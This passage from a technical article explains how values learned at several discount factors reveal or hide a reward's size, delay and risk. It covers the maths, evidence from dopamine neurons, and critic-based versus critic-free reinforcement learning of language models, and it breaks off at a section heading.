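This happens because D weights each delay by its share of the value. At γ = 0.9, the discounted reward is 1.181 and the penalty is −1, leaving a value of 0.181. The reward's share is therefore 653 per cent and the penalty's is −553 per cent, which makes D 32.6 steps. At γ = 0.99, D is 10.5 steps. Both delays are longer than the reward's actual delay of 5 steps, and the implied delay of 17 steps lies between them.

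The problem is worst when cost and reward nearly cancel. In this example they cancel exactly at γ = 0.871, which is equivalent to an interest rate of 14.9 per cent per step. In finance this is the internal rate of return, the rate at which an investment breaks even. Replacing the 0.9 head with one at 0.88 raises the implied delay from 17 steps to 24. With a head below 0.871, one value is negative and the other positive, so their ratio is negative and has no real logarithm, and the formula gives no delay.

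An observer with only the values at 0.9 and 0.99 could not distinguish this future from a single reward of 1.07 about 17 steps away. A third head at 0.95 would have a value of 0.548. The values at 0.9 and 0.95 would then imply a delay of 20.5 steps, while those at 0.95 and 0.99 would imply 12.1 steps. The implied delay can fall as γ rises only if the stream contains an expected penalty, so the observer could rule out a single reward and infer that the agent expects a penalty, but not when it would come.

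### Counting the unknowns

Each head gives one equation in the unknown expected rewards. Masset and colleagues write the equations as a matrix with one row for each discount factor and one column for each future step. If the last possible reward comes at step T, there are T + 1 unknowns. Values at n different discount factors give n independent equations, provided n is no larger than T + 1. The reward streams that fit these equations form a set with T + 1 − n dimensions. For an episode of 100 steps, this set has 98 dimensions with two values and 90 with ten.

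For two discount factors, the streams that fit differ from one another by combinations of a simple three-step pattern:

γ₁γ₂, −(γ₁ + γ₂), 1

The reward pattern 0.891, −1.89, 1 over three consecutive steps has a discounted value of zero at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, wherever it starts in the episode. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 1 at each of steps 10, 11 and 12. Adding half the pattern changes these rewards to 1.446, 0.055 and 1.5 but leaves both discounted values unchanged. All three rewards are still positive, so knowing that there are no penalties would not rule out the new rewards.

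Knowing a limit on the number of rewards helps much more. If two streams each have rewards or penalties on at most K steps, their difference has at most 2K non-zero terms and therefore at most 2K − 1 sign changes, so values at 2K discount factors are enough to distinguish them. Two values are enough for one reward and four for two rewards, however long the episode is. Most of the streams in the 98 open dimensions of the 100-step episode have rewards on many steps, and an observer may or may not have grounds to exclude them.

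### Values at every discount factor

*A Local Temporal Difference Code for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Tano, Dayan and Pouget, 2020) shows that V, as a function of γ, is the z-transform of the expected reward stream. The z-transform converts a sequence into a function by multiplying its terms by successive powers of a variable and adding the results. It is invertible, so the values at all discount factors between 0 and 1 determine the expected reward m_t at every step.

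The inversion starts with the limit as γ approaches 0, where every future reward loses its weight and V approaches m₀. Subtracting m₀ from V and dividing by γ leaves m₁ + γm₂ + γ²m₃ + …, which approaches m₁ in the same limit. Repeating the procedure gives m₂, m₃ and the rest.

The drone's routes are a special case where one value is enough. At γ = 0.1, the four coins are worth 0.1111 and the original chest is worth 0.0004. The digits after the decimal point are the expected rewards at steps 1 to 4. This works because every expected reward is a whole number from 0 to 9, so each fits in one decimal place.

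The values of a future at many discount factors also determine its value under other kinds of discounting. Averaging γ^t evenly over all γ between 0 and 1 gives the hyperbola 1/(1 + t), so averaging V over the same range gives the hyperbolic value. This is 0.333 for a reward of 1 at step 2 and 0.211 for a reward of 2.323 at step 10. Fedus and colleagues train agents that discount hyperbolically by approximating such averages with a finite set of heads, each of which learns by ordinary TD methods.

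A real network has finitely many heads, so an observer can recover the full stream only approximately unless they know more about the stream. Tano and colleagues replace the exact inverse with a fixed matrix that converts a list of values into a list of expected rewards. In a noise-free example with a reward of 1 at step 1 and another at step 8, the matrix recovered both rewards exactly. *Predicting the future with a scale-invariant temporal memory for the past* (Goh, Ursekar and Howard, 2021) applies the same kind of inversion to memory, using units that forget past events at different rates. Its reconstruction of when events happened becomes precise only in a limit that requires infinite resources.

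Recovering a stream of rewards from noisy values is unstable, because very small errors in the values can produce large errors in the recovered rewards. Tano and colleagues therefore add a penalty on large recovered rewards. This stabilizes the result but makes later rewards look smaller and more spread out than they are. Masset and colleagues instead train a network to extract the delay from the values.

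## What stays hidden however many discount factors are added?

The values at every discount factor γ between 0 and 1 determine the average reward m_t at each step t, but nothing else about the future, because each value depends on the future only through those averages. Two futures with the same averages therefore have the same value at every γ. Anything computed from those values, such as implied delays, curvatures and hyperbolic values, is also the same for both.

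### Futures with the same expected rewards

A sure reward of 2.323 at step 10 and a 23.23 per cent chance of a reward of 10 at step 10 both give an m₁₀ of 2.323 and zero for every other m_t. Any pair of heads therefore implies a size of 2.323 and a delay of 10 steps in both cases.

Suppose an observer wants to know whether an agent expects a sure payoff now or an uncertain one far away. At γ = 0.9, a sure 0.81 now and a 23.23 per cent chance of 10 at step 10 are both worth 0.81. A second head at γ = 0.99 separates them, because the first is still worth 0.81 and the second is worth 2.101. The observer learns that the second payoff is ten steps away, but not that it is uncertain, because its probability and size affect the values only through their product, 2.323. A sure reward of 2.323 at step 10 would produce the same values.

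Uncertainty about timing can stay hidden in the same way. Compare a single reward of 1, equally likely to arrive at step 1 or step 19, with two sure rewards of 0.5, one at each of those steps. These tied at three discount factors earlier, and they tie at every γ because the expected reward at each step is the same in both cases.

The averages also leave out how rewards depend on one another, as with the drone's faulty gripper. If an agent has a 50 per cent chance of receiving a reward of 1 at step 1 and a 50 per cent chance of receiving a reward of 1 at step 2, its value at every γ is the same whether the two rewards always come together, never come together or are independent.

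No number of discount factors can reveal a penalty that cancels a reward at the same step, although a second one can reveal a penalty that cancels a reward at a different step. If a coin toss at step 5 brings either +100 or −100, the expected reward m₅ is zero, and the value at every γ is the same as if nothing were going to happen.

An agent that only maximises expected discounted reward has no reason to prefer one of these futures to another, but the difference between them matters to an agent that avoids risk and to anyone who wants to know what an agent expects.

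### When an expected reward is a probability

If the observer knows that every reward is either 0 or some constant c, then m_t = c × P(R_t = c), and dividing m_t by c gives the probability of a reward at step t. For example, if all rewards are known to be 0 or 10, an m₁₀ of 2.323 means a 23.23 per cent chance of a reward at step 10. Atari agents often come close to this condition because engineers commonly clip the game's rewards to −1, 0 or 1.

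If the agent can also receive at most one reward per episode, these probabilities describe the future completely. They give the chance that the reward arrives at each step, and the remainder is the chance that it never comes. Without that limit, the probabilities are still the same for all three versions of the two payments above.

If rewards can be anything from 0 to 10, an m₁₀ of 2.323 means only that the chance of some reward at step 10 is at least 23.23 per cent. The reward's variance at that step can range from 0, for the sure payment, to 17.8, for the gamble.

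Tano and colleagues use this exception by training additional learners on a transformed reward, which in the ideal case is 1 if the original reward exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The expected transformed reward at step t is then P(R_t > threshold), whatever the sizes of the original rewards. With a threshold of 5, the sure reward of 2.323 becomes 0, so its value is zero at every γ. The gamble's value is 0.081 at γ = 0.9 and 0.210 at γ = 0.99. These two values imply a delay of 10 steps and a "size" of 0.2323, which is the probability of winning.

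Repeating this for many thresholds gives the whole distribution of the reward at each step. In one of the paper's examples, the agent receives +2 or −2 with equal probability at steps 0 and 1, then +1 or −1 at steps 2 and 3. If the later outcomes are also equally likely, an ordinary critic's value is zero at every γ. The threshold learners recover all four pairs of outcomes, slightly blurred because the simulation uses smooth S-shaped functions instead of sharp thresholds. But they can't show whether a +2 at step 0 makes a +2 at step 1 more likely, because each learner still averages over one step at a time.

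### The return distribution at one discount factor

Learning the return distribution instead of only its mean also exposes the gamble, even with a single γ. This distribution gives the probability of each possible discounted total. At γ = 0.9, the sure 2.323 always gives a total of 0.81. The gamble gives 0 with a probability of 76.77 per cent and 3.487 with a probability of 23.23 per cent.

One family of methods learns this distribution with a group of TD learners that each multiply positive errors by one rate and negative errors by another. Each learner settles at the value where the weighted errors balance, which statisticians call an expectile. For the gamble, a learner that weights both equally settles at the mean, 0.81. One that gives positive errors nine times the weight of negative ones settles at 2.55, and one with the opposite weighting settles at 0.11. For the sure reward, all three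 settle at 0.81.

The return distribution distinguishes the two futures that no set of values can, but it again conflates size with delay. At γ = 0.9, an immediate 23.23 per cent chance of 3.487 has the same return distribution as the same chance of 10 at step 10. Tano and colleagues make the same point with a state that leads to either a near reward or a far one. Moving the far reward one step closer and multiplying its size by γ leaves the distribution unchanged.

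In the simulation, the near reward is 0.6 and the far reward is 1 at step 5. At γ = 0.9, the far reward would be worth 0.59, so the return would hardly vary. An observer who saw only the return's distribution might conclude that the future was almost certain, although the agent faces two quite different outcomes.

The table shows what each kind of readout gives for three futures that are all worth 0.81 at γ = 0.9. The first is a sure reward of 2.323 at step 10. The second, the distant gamble, is a 23.23 per cent chance of 10 at step 10. The third, the immediate gamble, is a 23.23 per cent chance of 3.487 now.

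| | Mean of the return | Distribution of the return |
|---|---|---|
| One discount factor | All three look the same | The sure reward stands out; the two gambles look the same |
| Many discount factors | The immediate gamble stands out; the sure reward and the distant gamble look the same | All three look different |

### One reward per episode

The bottom right cell of the table combines both kinds of information. When an episode contains at most one reward, the return distributions at all discount factors determine the probability of every combination of reward size and time.

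Suppose a positive reward of random size R comes at a random step T. The return is Rγ^T, so

ln(return) = ln R + T ln γ

Each possible outcome is a point on a plane, with T on one axis and ln R on the other. The return distribution at one γ gives the projection of these points onto a line, and changing γ rotates the line. Harald Cramér and Herman Wold proved that the projections onto all lines determine the distribution of the points.

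Discount factors between 0 and 1 cover only some of the possible directions. Cholaquidis and Hernández-Banadik (2026), in *Weak convergence from projections along a positive-measure set of directions*, prove a version that needs only a set of directions with positive measure, such as a continuous range of angles. It requires each shadow to have finite moments that determine its distribution, which is always true if T and ln R are bounded. Applied to a single reward, the argument goes as follows:

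1. Write x for ln γ. The average of (ln R + xT)^m is a polynomial in x.
2. Its coefficients are multiples of the averages of (ln R)^(m−k) T^k, for k from 0 to m.
3. Knowing the polynomial over a range of x fixes every coefficient.
4. Doing this for every m gives all the joint moments of T and ln R, and these determine their joint distribution.

Outcomes without a reward are easy to add, because they give a return of zero at every γ.

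Two discount factors are not always enough, even with one reward per episode. Consider these futures, each with two equally likely outcomes:

- 0.45 now, or 1 at step 2
- 0.5 at step 1, or 0.9 at step 1

At γ = 0.9, each future gives a return of either 0.45 or 0.81. At γ = 0.5, each gives either 0.25 or 0.45. The distributions don't show which return at one γ goes with which return at the other, and each pairing describes a possible future. A third distribution, at γ = 0.99, distinguishes the two futures, since the first gives 0.45 or 0.980 and the second gives 0.495 or 0.891.

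*A Cramér–Wold theorem for elliptical distributions* (Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford, 2022) cites Heppes's result that if each future has at most k possible combinations of size and time, distributions at k + 1 discount factors are enough to tell the futures apart.

### Several rewards

With several rewards in an episode, the return is a sum, and its logarithm no longer splits into a size and a delay. The average of the squared return shows what is lost:

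E[(Σ γ^t R_t)²] = Σ γ^n c_n, where c_n is the sum of E[R_s R_t] over all pairs with s + t = n

Even with every γ available, the average squared returns determine only the totals c_n. For example, c₂ is 2E[R₀R₂] + E[R₁²], so more variance in the reward at step 1 can offset a weaker correlation between the rewards at steps 0 and 2, leaving c₂ unchanged. An episode of 100 steps has 5,050 distinct averages E[R_s R_t], but the squared returns give only 199 equations for them.

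Even the complete return distributions at every discount factor don't always reveal which rewards are uncertain. Suppose the rewards at steps 0, 1 and 2 each have a mean of 5. In one future, they are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. In another, the middle reward is always 5, while the first and last are jointly normal, each with a variance of 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. In both futures, the return is normally distributed with mean 5(1 + γ + γ²) and variance 1 + γ² + γ⁴, so the return distributions agree at every γ. An observer who had them all still couldn't tell whether the middle reward was uncertain.

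Fraiman and colleagues explain geometrically when such ties occur. The return at a given γ is the projection of the point (R₀, R₁, R₂) in the direction (1, γ, γ²). In every direction of this form, the first coordinate times the third equals the square of the second. Their theorem implies that when all the directions satisfy one fixed quadratic equation of this kind, any bell-curve distribution that is not confined to a plane shares its projections in those directions with a different distribution.

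If only finitely many reward streams are possible, the return distributions at every γ determine the probability of each stream, because two different streams have the same return at only finitely many discount factors. In the earlier example of two possible payments of 1, the return at γ = 0.9 is either 0 or 1.71 if the payments always come together, and either 0.9 or 0.81 if they never do.

That guarantee is hard to use in practice. With a reward of 0 or 1 at each of twenty steps, there are more than a million possible reward streams. At γ = 0.9, all their returns lie between 0 and 8.8, with an average gap of less than 0.00001 between neighboring returns. A critic would need very high precision to tell them apart.

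Tano and colleagues handle several rewards by adding learners with memory. Such a learner treats the discounted sum of a few consecutive rewards as a single reward, so an observer can recover the distribution of that sum at each future time from the learner's values. With learners that sum over windows of every length, the observer could also recover each E[R_s R_t] by comparing the window from s to t with the windows that leave out the reward at one or both ends.

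The full scheme needs on the order of N³ learners, for N settings each of discount factor, threshold and memory, while an expectile method needs on the order of N. The advantage of the full scheme is that each learner learns from its own errors alone. An expectile learner needs a sample from the next state's return distribution, which the system must first reconstruct from all the learners together.

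The larger scheme also adapts faster. If an episode suddenly ends earlier than it used to, the agent can drop the rewards beyond the new end and recompute its values immediately. In a simulation with such a change at trial 1,500, the expectile learners had to relearn their values.

### Combining time and risk in one agent

An agent's attitudes to delay and to risk can favor different choices. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) demonstrates this in a grid where an agent chooses one of six targets. One target always pays 20, and each of the others pays one of two equally likely amounts. The agent's best target is different for each of six combinations of discounting and risk aversion.

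| Attitude to risk | Best target with γ = 0.8 | Best target with hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + t) |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 70 or 0, at step 3 | 40 or 0, at step 1 |
| Moderately averse | 40 or 10, at step 5 | 70 or 20, at step 9 |
| Strongly averse | A sure 20, at step 7 | 40 or 30, at step 11 |

Hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-indifferent agent choose an earlier target than it does with γ = 0.8, but makes both cautious agents choose a later one. It penalises early steps of delay more heavily and later steps less heavily, so the indifferent agent takes the nearest gamble and the cautious agents wait for a safer payoff.

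For larger problems, Moghimi and colleagues train a network to estimate a return distribution at each of several discount factors γ. The agent approximates hyperbolic discounting by taking a weighted sum of these distributions quantile by quantile, combining the worst outcomes at each γ, then the next worst, and so on up to the best. It then picks the action whose combined distribution best fits its risk preference.

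This procedure assumes that an outcome that is good at one γ is also good at the others. The future that gives a reward of either 0.45 now or 1 at step 2 violates this assumption, because the later reward is worth more at γ = 0.9 and less at γ = 0.5. If both discount factors have equal weight, the true combined returns are 0.45 and 0.53. Adding quantiles gives 0.35 and 0.63, which are the correct returns for the other future, where the reward is 0.5 or 0.9 at step 1. A cautious agent would therefore greatly overestimate the risk.

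The remedy is to learn the joint distribution of the returns, which is how often each combination of returns at the different discount factors occurs in the same episode. With as many discount factors as reward steps, the joint distribution would determine the probability of every reward stream, because an observer could solve for the individual rewards in each episode. Moghimi and colleagues leave learning this distribution to future work.

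The experiments on Atari games test a different part of the method. In 39 of 50 games, an agent with hyperbolic discounting that kept track of elapsed time outscored one that restarted its discounting at every step, with a median improvement of 18 per cent.

### Probability and magnitude in the brain

Neuroscientists have found the same ambiguity in dopamine neurons, whose firing resembles a TD error. When a cue unexpectedly announces a reward, the error is close to the cue's value, so the response roughly measures that value. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (Schultz, 2010) reviews recordings from monkeys in which this response grew with both the probability and the size of the reward, but did not differ between combinations of the two with the same expected value. The response also shrank as the delay before the reward rose from 2 to 16 seconds, which looked just like the effect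 of a smaller reward. The paper also describes a separate, slower dopamine signal that carries information about risk.

Other parts of the brain encode some of these quantities separately. *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* reports on 156 amygdala neurons. One responded more strongly to cues for a more probable reward but hardly at all to cues for a larger one, and another did the opposite.

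Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, looked for signs that neurons in macaques learn a whole reward distribution. They measured each neuron's reversal point, the reward prospect at which its firing goes from below its average to above it. In the anterior cingulate cortex, 41 of 213 neurons signalled prediction errors, and their reversal points differed consistently between neurons. Neurons with higher, more optimistic reversal points also tended to respond relatively more to good surprises (correlation 0.41), as expectile learning predicts.

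In *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Sousa (2024) looked for diversity in time and magnitude at once. The underlying theory, time–magnitude reinforcement learning, uses a grid of TD learners. Discount factors vary across the columns, and the relative weighting of positive and negative errors varies across the rows. The discount factors also adapt to the delays the animal has experienced.

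The experiment used six mice and five odours. Four odours each signalled 4.5 microlitres of water, after 0, 1.5, 3 or 6 seconds. The fifth signalled a random amount after 3 seconds: 1, 2.75, 4.5, 6.25 or 8 microlitres, with the extremes somewhat more likely than the rest. This amount also averaged 4.5 microlitres, so critics that learn only averages would give the fifth odour the same value as the odour for the fixed reward at 3 seconds, at every discount factor.

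Discount factors varied consistently across 43 dopamine neurons. A decoder combined the neurons' responses from 200 to 650 milliseconds after an odour began and recovered roughly when the water would come. The decoded time was earlier on trials when the mice began licking earlier.

The neurons also carried information about the spread of amounts. When the water arrived, their reversal points had a variance of 2.6 for the random amount and 0.81 for the fixed one. Once Sousa corrected for each neuron's discounting, the responses to the random-amount odour correlated with these reversal points, so the information was already present 3 seconds before the reward. After a run of larger rewards, the decoded amount changed but the decoded time did not.

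These results don't contradict the recordings that Schultz reviews, because two cues can produce the same average response even when individual neurons respond to them differently. Differences in discounting among the neurons carry the timing, but discount factors alone could not supply the spread of amounts, which comes from differences in optimism.

Sousa mapped the probability of each reward amount at each time by decoding the distributions of times and amounts separately and multiplying them. This was valid in the task because the amount did not depend on the delay once the odour was known. It would fail for an odour that could be followed by either a small early reward or a large late one, because the product would also assign probability to small late rewards and large early ones. Sousa notes that recording from enough neurons could make the independence assumption unnecessary.

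The close match between the decoded and true times is partly a result of tuning, because Sousa chose the smoothing by eye to make the decoded times resemble the true ones. The map also pools neurons from many separate recordings, and no single mouse's neurons produced it on their own. The supplement to the published version, *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, lists 21 sessions, none with more than six identified neurons, and one mouse supplied 17 of the 43 neurons.

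The supplement also gives mixed evidence that the discount factors adapt. The factors fell, as predicted, when the experimenters removed the longest delay (p = 0.04), but the predicted rise after they removed the shortest delay was not statistically significant (p = 0.3).

Sousa also simulated a mouse choosing between three feeding patches. The first gave a reward of 2.5 early in the night, the second gave 1 or 4 with equal probability over the same period, and the third gave 4 later on. The first two patches have the same expected rewards and therefore the same value at every discount factor. When the simulated mouse became hungry, large rewards became more valuable. An agent with the full map could then switch to the second patch immediately by reweighting the amounts it already expected, while an agent with a single value per patch had to learn the new preference by trial and error.

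## Have experiments shown that several discount factors separate size from delay?

Simulations have shown that several discount factors can separate the size of a single reward from its delay. The evidence in animals is less complete. The responses of dopamine neurons with different discount factors reveal when a reward is due, but the cues in the main experiment differed only in delay. Masset and colleagues published both the simulations and the neuron recordings in *Nature* in June 2025.

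### A network that outputs the delay

In the simulation, an agent moves along a track of 15 states, and a cue at the start predicts one reward. In the 2023 preprint, the reward's size and delay are whole numbers from 1 to 15. Both stay fixed while the agent learns the cue's value by TD learning. They then change for the next episode, and the agent starts learning from scratch.

The agent learns the cue's value at one, two or three of the discount factors 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99. A small neural network receives only these values and outputs one of 15 possible delays. It trains on 1,000 episodes, and the only feedback is whether each answer was right. Random guessing would be right 6.7 per cent of the time.

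Even with only one discount factor, the network receives three inputs, because the agent learns the value three times at the same γ. Masset and colleagues tested this setup with each of the three factors and reported the best result. Extra inputs alone therefore can't explain the advantage of different discount factors. Networks with several factors could separate the delay from the size, while those with a single factor could not reach perfect accuracy. Precision generally depended on the number of discount factors.

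A second task is stricter because it requires the reward's size as well as its delay. The network must output the reward's hyperbolic value, R/(1 + 0.9t), for sizes from 1 to 4 and delays from 1 to 8. The 32 possible answers are all different, so a correct answer identifies both the size and the delay. Networks with several discount factors did this reliably, but networks with one did not.

Masset and colleagues also ran a version with two rewards. Three values are too few to determine both rewards' sizes and delays unless the network also uses the fact that these are whole numbers.

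### Why the simulation needs noise

Without noise, a single discount factor would be nearly enough for the one-reward task. There are only 225 combinations of size and delay, and at γ = 0.99 no two of them have the same value. For instance, a value of 4.755 can come only from a reward of 5 at step 5. A network could identify the size and delay correctly every time by memorising which combination produces each value.

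At γ = 0.9, the only rewards with exactly the same discounted value are a reward of 9 and a reward of 10 one step later, so a perfect lookup table would give the right delay for 94 per cent of combinations of size and delay. At γ = 0.6, there are more ties, such as 3 at one step and 5 at the next, but the table would still be right for 81 per cent. The ambiguity comes mostly from limited precision if sizes and delays are whole numbers within a known range, but no amount of precision resolves it if they can take any value.

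Masset and colleagues added noise to prevent this kind of memorising. In each episode, they drew the learning rate from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.001, and varied the number of TD updates between 59 and 99. At γ = 0.99, one more step of delay changes the value by only 1 per cent. If each update is one run along the track, the value for a reward of 5 at step 5 can be anywhere from about 2.6 to 4.5, even with the learning rate fixed at 0.1. Many other combinations of size and delay give values in that range.

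This noise affects a single value much more than a ratio, where it cancels if all the value heads share the same learning rate and number of runs.

Separate errors in each head would not cancel. A 10 per cent error in one value shifts the implied delay by about one step when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.99, but by only 0.2 steps when they are 0.6 and 0.99. However, at γ = 0.6, a reward at step 15 keeps less than 0.05 per cent of its size, so even a tiny absolute error can exceed it. Widely spaced discount factors therefore work well only for short delays.

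### A long delay or too little training?

A low value may mean that a reward is far away or that the critic has not yet learned much about it. Masset and colleagues tested this by fixing the reward's size at 1 and varying both its delay and the number of runs before the network had to output the delay.

The effect of training has a simple form if all values start at zero and the agent updates each state once per run, in order. After N runs, the value is

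V = rγ^t × F

where F is the probability of getting at least t + 1 heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with a probability equal to the learning rate. F rises towards 1 with training. It depends on the delay, the learning rate and the number of runs, but not on γ, so it cancels from the ratio. The table gives two examples with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Future | Runs so far | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 | Implied delay |
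|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reward of 1 at step 2 | 20 | 0.262 | 0.317 | 2 steps |
| A reward of 1 at step 5 | 60 | 0.332 | 0.535 | 5 steps |

The later reward has a higher value than the earlier one at both discount factors, because the agent has had more practice with it. An observer who saw the values at only one discount factor might conclude that the later reward was closer. The ratio of a reward's values at the two discount factors gives the correct delay for each reward.

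Networks with several discount factors could still decode the delay when learning was incomplete. In another version, the agent learned about two branches of different lengths, between 5 and 15 steps, after travelling each one between 1 and 99 times, and the network had to pick the shorter branch. Several discount factors allow the network to judge length regardless of how familiar each branch is, whereas a single factor can make the more familiar branch look shorter.

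Masset and colleagues' proof that the pattern survives unfinished learning has four conditions, and small departures from them can matter a great deal:

- **Similar learning rates.** Suppose the γ = 0.99 head in the first row learns at a rate of 0.05 instead of 0.1. Its value after 20 runs is then only 0.074, and the implied delay is −13 steps, which wrongly suggests a penalty.
- **Similar starting values.** If the γ = 0.99 head started too high and its value is still 0.05 above the figure in the table, the implied delay is 3.5 steps instead of 2.
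- **Fixed times.** If the date is random and the reward has come early on every run so far, the values contain no trace of the possible late date.
- **Positive rewards.** As in a trained critic, a penalty can hide a reward at the same step.

Even when all four conditions hold, the implied delay is reliable during training only if there is a single reward. Suppose a reward of 1 comes at step 1 and another at step 10. After 60 runs at a learning rate of 0.1, the critic has learned 99 per cent of the early reward's contribution but only 3 per cent of the late one's. The delay implied by the values at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 is then 1.2 steps, and it rises to 4.4 once learning is complete. The proof shows that the late reward affects the values, but the effect may be too small to detect.

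Masset and colleagues also tested how well an agent chose after learning from only three runs in a maze with two forks. Two states always gave a reward of 1, and every other state gave a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5. The agent chose correctly 77 per cent of the time with a discount factor of 0.6 alone, 83 per cent with 0.99 alone, and 94 per cent with both.

A short horizon works better near a sure reward because it excludes the random rewards beyond it, but a long horizon is needed to detect the sure reward from far away. Masset and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network's ability to estimate how far away the sure rewards are. Since those rewards are always the same size, this task doesn't test whether the network can separate delay from size.

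### Decoding delay from dopamine neurons

For the recordings, Masset and colleagues trained mice to associate four odours with water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The mice began licking later when the odour signalled a longer wait, so they had learned the delays. The analysis covers 50 of 78 identified dopamine neurons. These 50 are not a random sample, because a neuron was included only if it responded strongly enough to the odours and fit the discounting model on trials held back for testing.

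Because the mice couldn't predict which odour was coming, a neuron's response to an odour was roughly the odour's discounted value plus a constant. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour that signalled the shortest delay, while others responded gradually less as the delay grew.

The average discount factor was 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. At 0.56, a reward 9.375 seconds away is discounted to 0.4 per cent of its size. At 0.77, one standard deviation higher, it is discounted to about 9 per cent. Most of the information about the longest delay must therefore come from the neurons that discount least.

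Masset and colleagues estimated each neuron's discount factor from half of the trials. They then applied an approximate inverse of the z-transform to the responses from the other half, which gave a probability for each possible delay. The table shows whether these probabilities were closer to the true delay than those from two controls. One control shuffled the responses among the neurons, and the other assumed a single discount factor for all neurons.

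| True delay | Closer than with shuffled neurons? | Closer than with a single discount factor? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | Yes (P = 0.00012) | No (P = 1) |
| 1.5 s | Yes (P < 10⁻²⁰) | Yes (P < 10⁻³¹) |
| 3.75 s | Yes (P < 10⁻²⁰) | Yes (P = 0.0135) |
| 9.375 s | Yes (P < 10⁻²⁰) | Yes (P < 10⁻¹⁴) |

The tests are one-sided, so a P value of 1 at 0.6 seconds means that the single-discount model was, if anything, more accurate there. This may be because the model's output can't reflect differences between neurons. If its inverse works in the same way, it gives the same curve for every odour, with the highest probability at the earliest times. That curve would suit the shortest delay regardless of how the neurons responded.

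The shuffled control leaves the average response unchanged. That average falls as the delay grows, so a decoder could infer the delay from the average alone if the reward size were known. Decoding failed after shuffling, so the decoder must have relied on the pattern across neurons.

The experiment does not show that the pattern stays the same when the reward's size changes. The decoder also scales its output so the probabilities add up to 1, which discards any information about overall size. A direct test would combine several sizes with several delays and check whether the decoded delay depends only on the true delay. Sousa's experiment came closer because one of its odours signalled a random amount of water, but that odour had only one delay and the same average amount as the others.

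The review *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* describes earlier rodent experiments in which dopamine neurons responded to both the size and the delay of a reward, and the two responses were highly correlated. This could mean only that some neurons respond more strongly to everything, in which case a larger reward would leave the relative pattern across neurons intact. But if the neurons that discount most steeply are also disproportionately sensitive to size, a larger reward would change the pattern and could be mistaken for a different delay.

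### Are the neurons' discount factors real?

The decoding is partly circular, because Masset and colleagues estimated the discount factors from responses to the same four delays that they then decoded. They addressed this with a second task, in which mice moved along a virtual corridor and received a reward after about 7.35 seconds. Of 90 neurons, 53 became significantly more active as the mice approached the reward, and 32 became significantly less active.

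Differences in discounting could explain both trends. Suppose the value V rises by a factor of 1/γ₀ at each step, and a neuron computes its TD error with its own discount factor γ. The error is then (γ/γ₀ − 1)V. As the reward approaches, the error becomes more positive if γ is greater than γ₀ and more negative if γ is smaller.

For the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, discount factors correlated at 0.45 between the tasks. Using the factors from the corridor task, Masset and colleagues could also decode the three longer delays in the odour task better than with shuffled data, but not the 0.6-second delay. This is good evidence that the differences in discounting are properties of the neurons and not just a product of one task.

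The explanation of the corridor responses depends on all the neurons sharing one value function. But a multi-discount readout requires a separate value for each discount factor. If each head learned its own value, a fully trained head would have no TD error on the way to a predictable reward. Masset and colleagues obtained similar results with a model in which the neurons have separate values but share an expectation of when the reward will come.

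Gradual forgetting of learned values may also cause the varied responses. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* (Kato and Morita, 2025) shows that such forgetting can explain why some dopamine signals rise before a predictable reward while others respond only to the cue. Forgetting can look like steeper discounting. If each visit to a state corrects 10 per cent of the error and the critic then forgets 1 per cent of the value, a critic with γ = 0.99 ends up discounting as if γ were about 0.90. The cause may matter little for decoding a delay, as long as the observer knows how quickly each neuron's response declines with delay.

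Studies disagree about the shape of that decline. Masset and colleagues found that exponential curves fitted individual neurons slightly but significantly better than hyperbolic ones. The review *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes monkey recordings that generally favoured hyperbolic curves. Masset and colleagues suggest that the monkey study was biased because its measure for zero delay was the response to unannounced rewards, which is typically large. In their own data, decoding was less accurate with hyperbolic curves than with exponential ones at every delay except 0.6 seconds.

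Evidence that discounting differs within the brain also comes from rats. Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, measured dopamine release in three parts of the striatum, a region that receives dopamine signals. The dorsolateral part had the shortest time horizon and the ventral part the longest, both in how far back past rewards affected the signal and in how steeply the signal discounted future rewards.

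The same study casts doubt on whether the brain can read delays correctly before learning is complete. Mohebi and colleagues estimated that each new outcome changed expectations most in the dorsolateral striatum and least in the ventral striatum. If areas with longer horizons also learn more slowly, the assumption of similar learning rates is wrong, and the implied delay would be too short early in training.

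Harkin (2026), in *Multi-timescale reward prediction learning dynamics with entangled connectivity*, points out that learning several time horizons in parallel depends on unrealistic one-to-one connections between groups of dopamine neurons and groups of striatal neurons. In simulations where each group connected to several others, the network eventually learned valid predictions, but each mixed several time horizons, so a decoder would have to undo the mixing before separating size from delay. During learning, the predictions sometimes overshot and oscillated, partly because the network learned coarse and fine distinctions between time horizons at different speeds.

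## What does the value of a half-written answer say in a language model?

Many language models learn to solve problems from a checking program that gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token is an action, the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and every reward before the end is zero.

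Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained models of up to 32 billion parameters in this way on about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems. Their critic, a separate language model with a value head, outputs a value after every token. The training target is 1 at every position in a correct answer and 0 at every position in a wrong one. The critic minimises its squared error, so its best output for an unfinished answer is the share of continuations that end correctly.

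Methods that train no critic dominate current practice, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). In one such method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) points out that this average estimates the value of the question before the model has written anything. If three of eight answers are correct, the estimate is 0.375, and GRPO uses it for every token of all eight. GRPO therefore provides no separate value for a half-written answer.

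### Success without length

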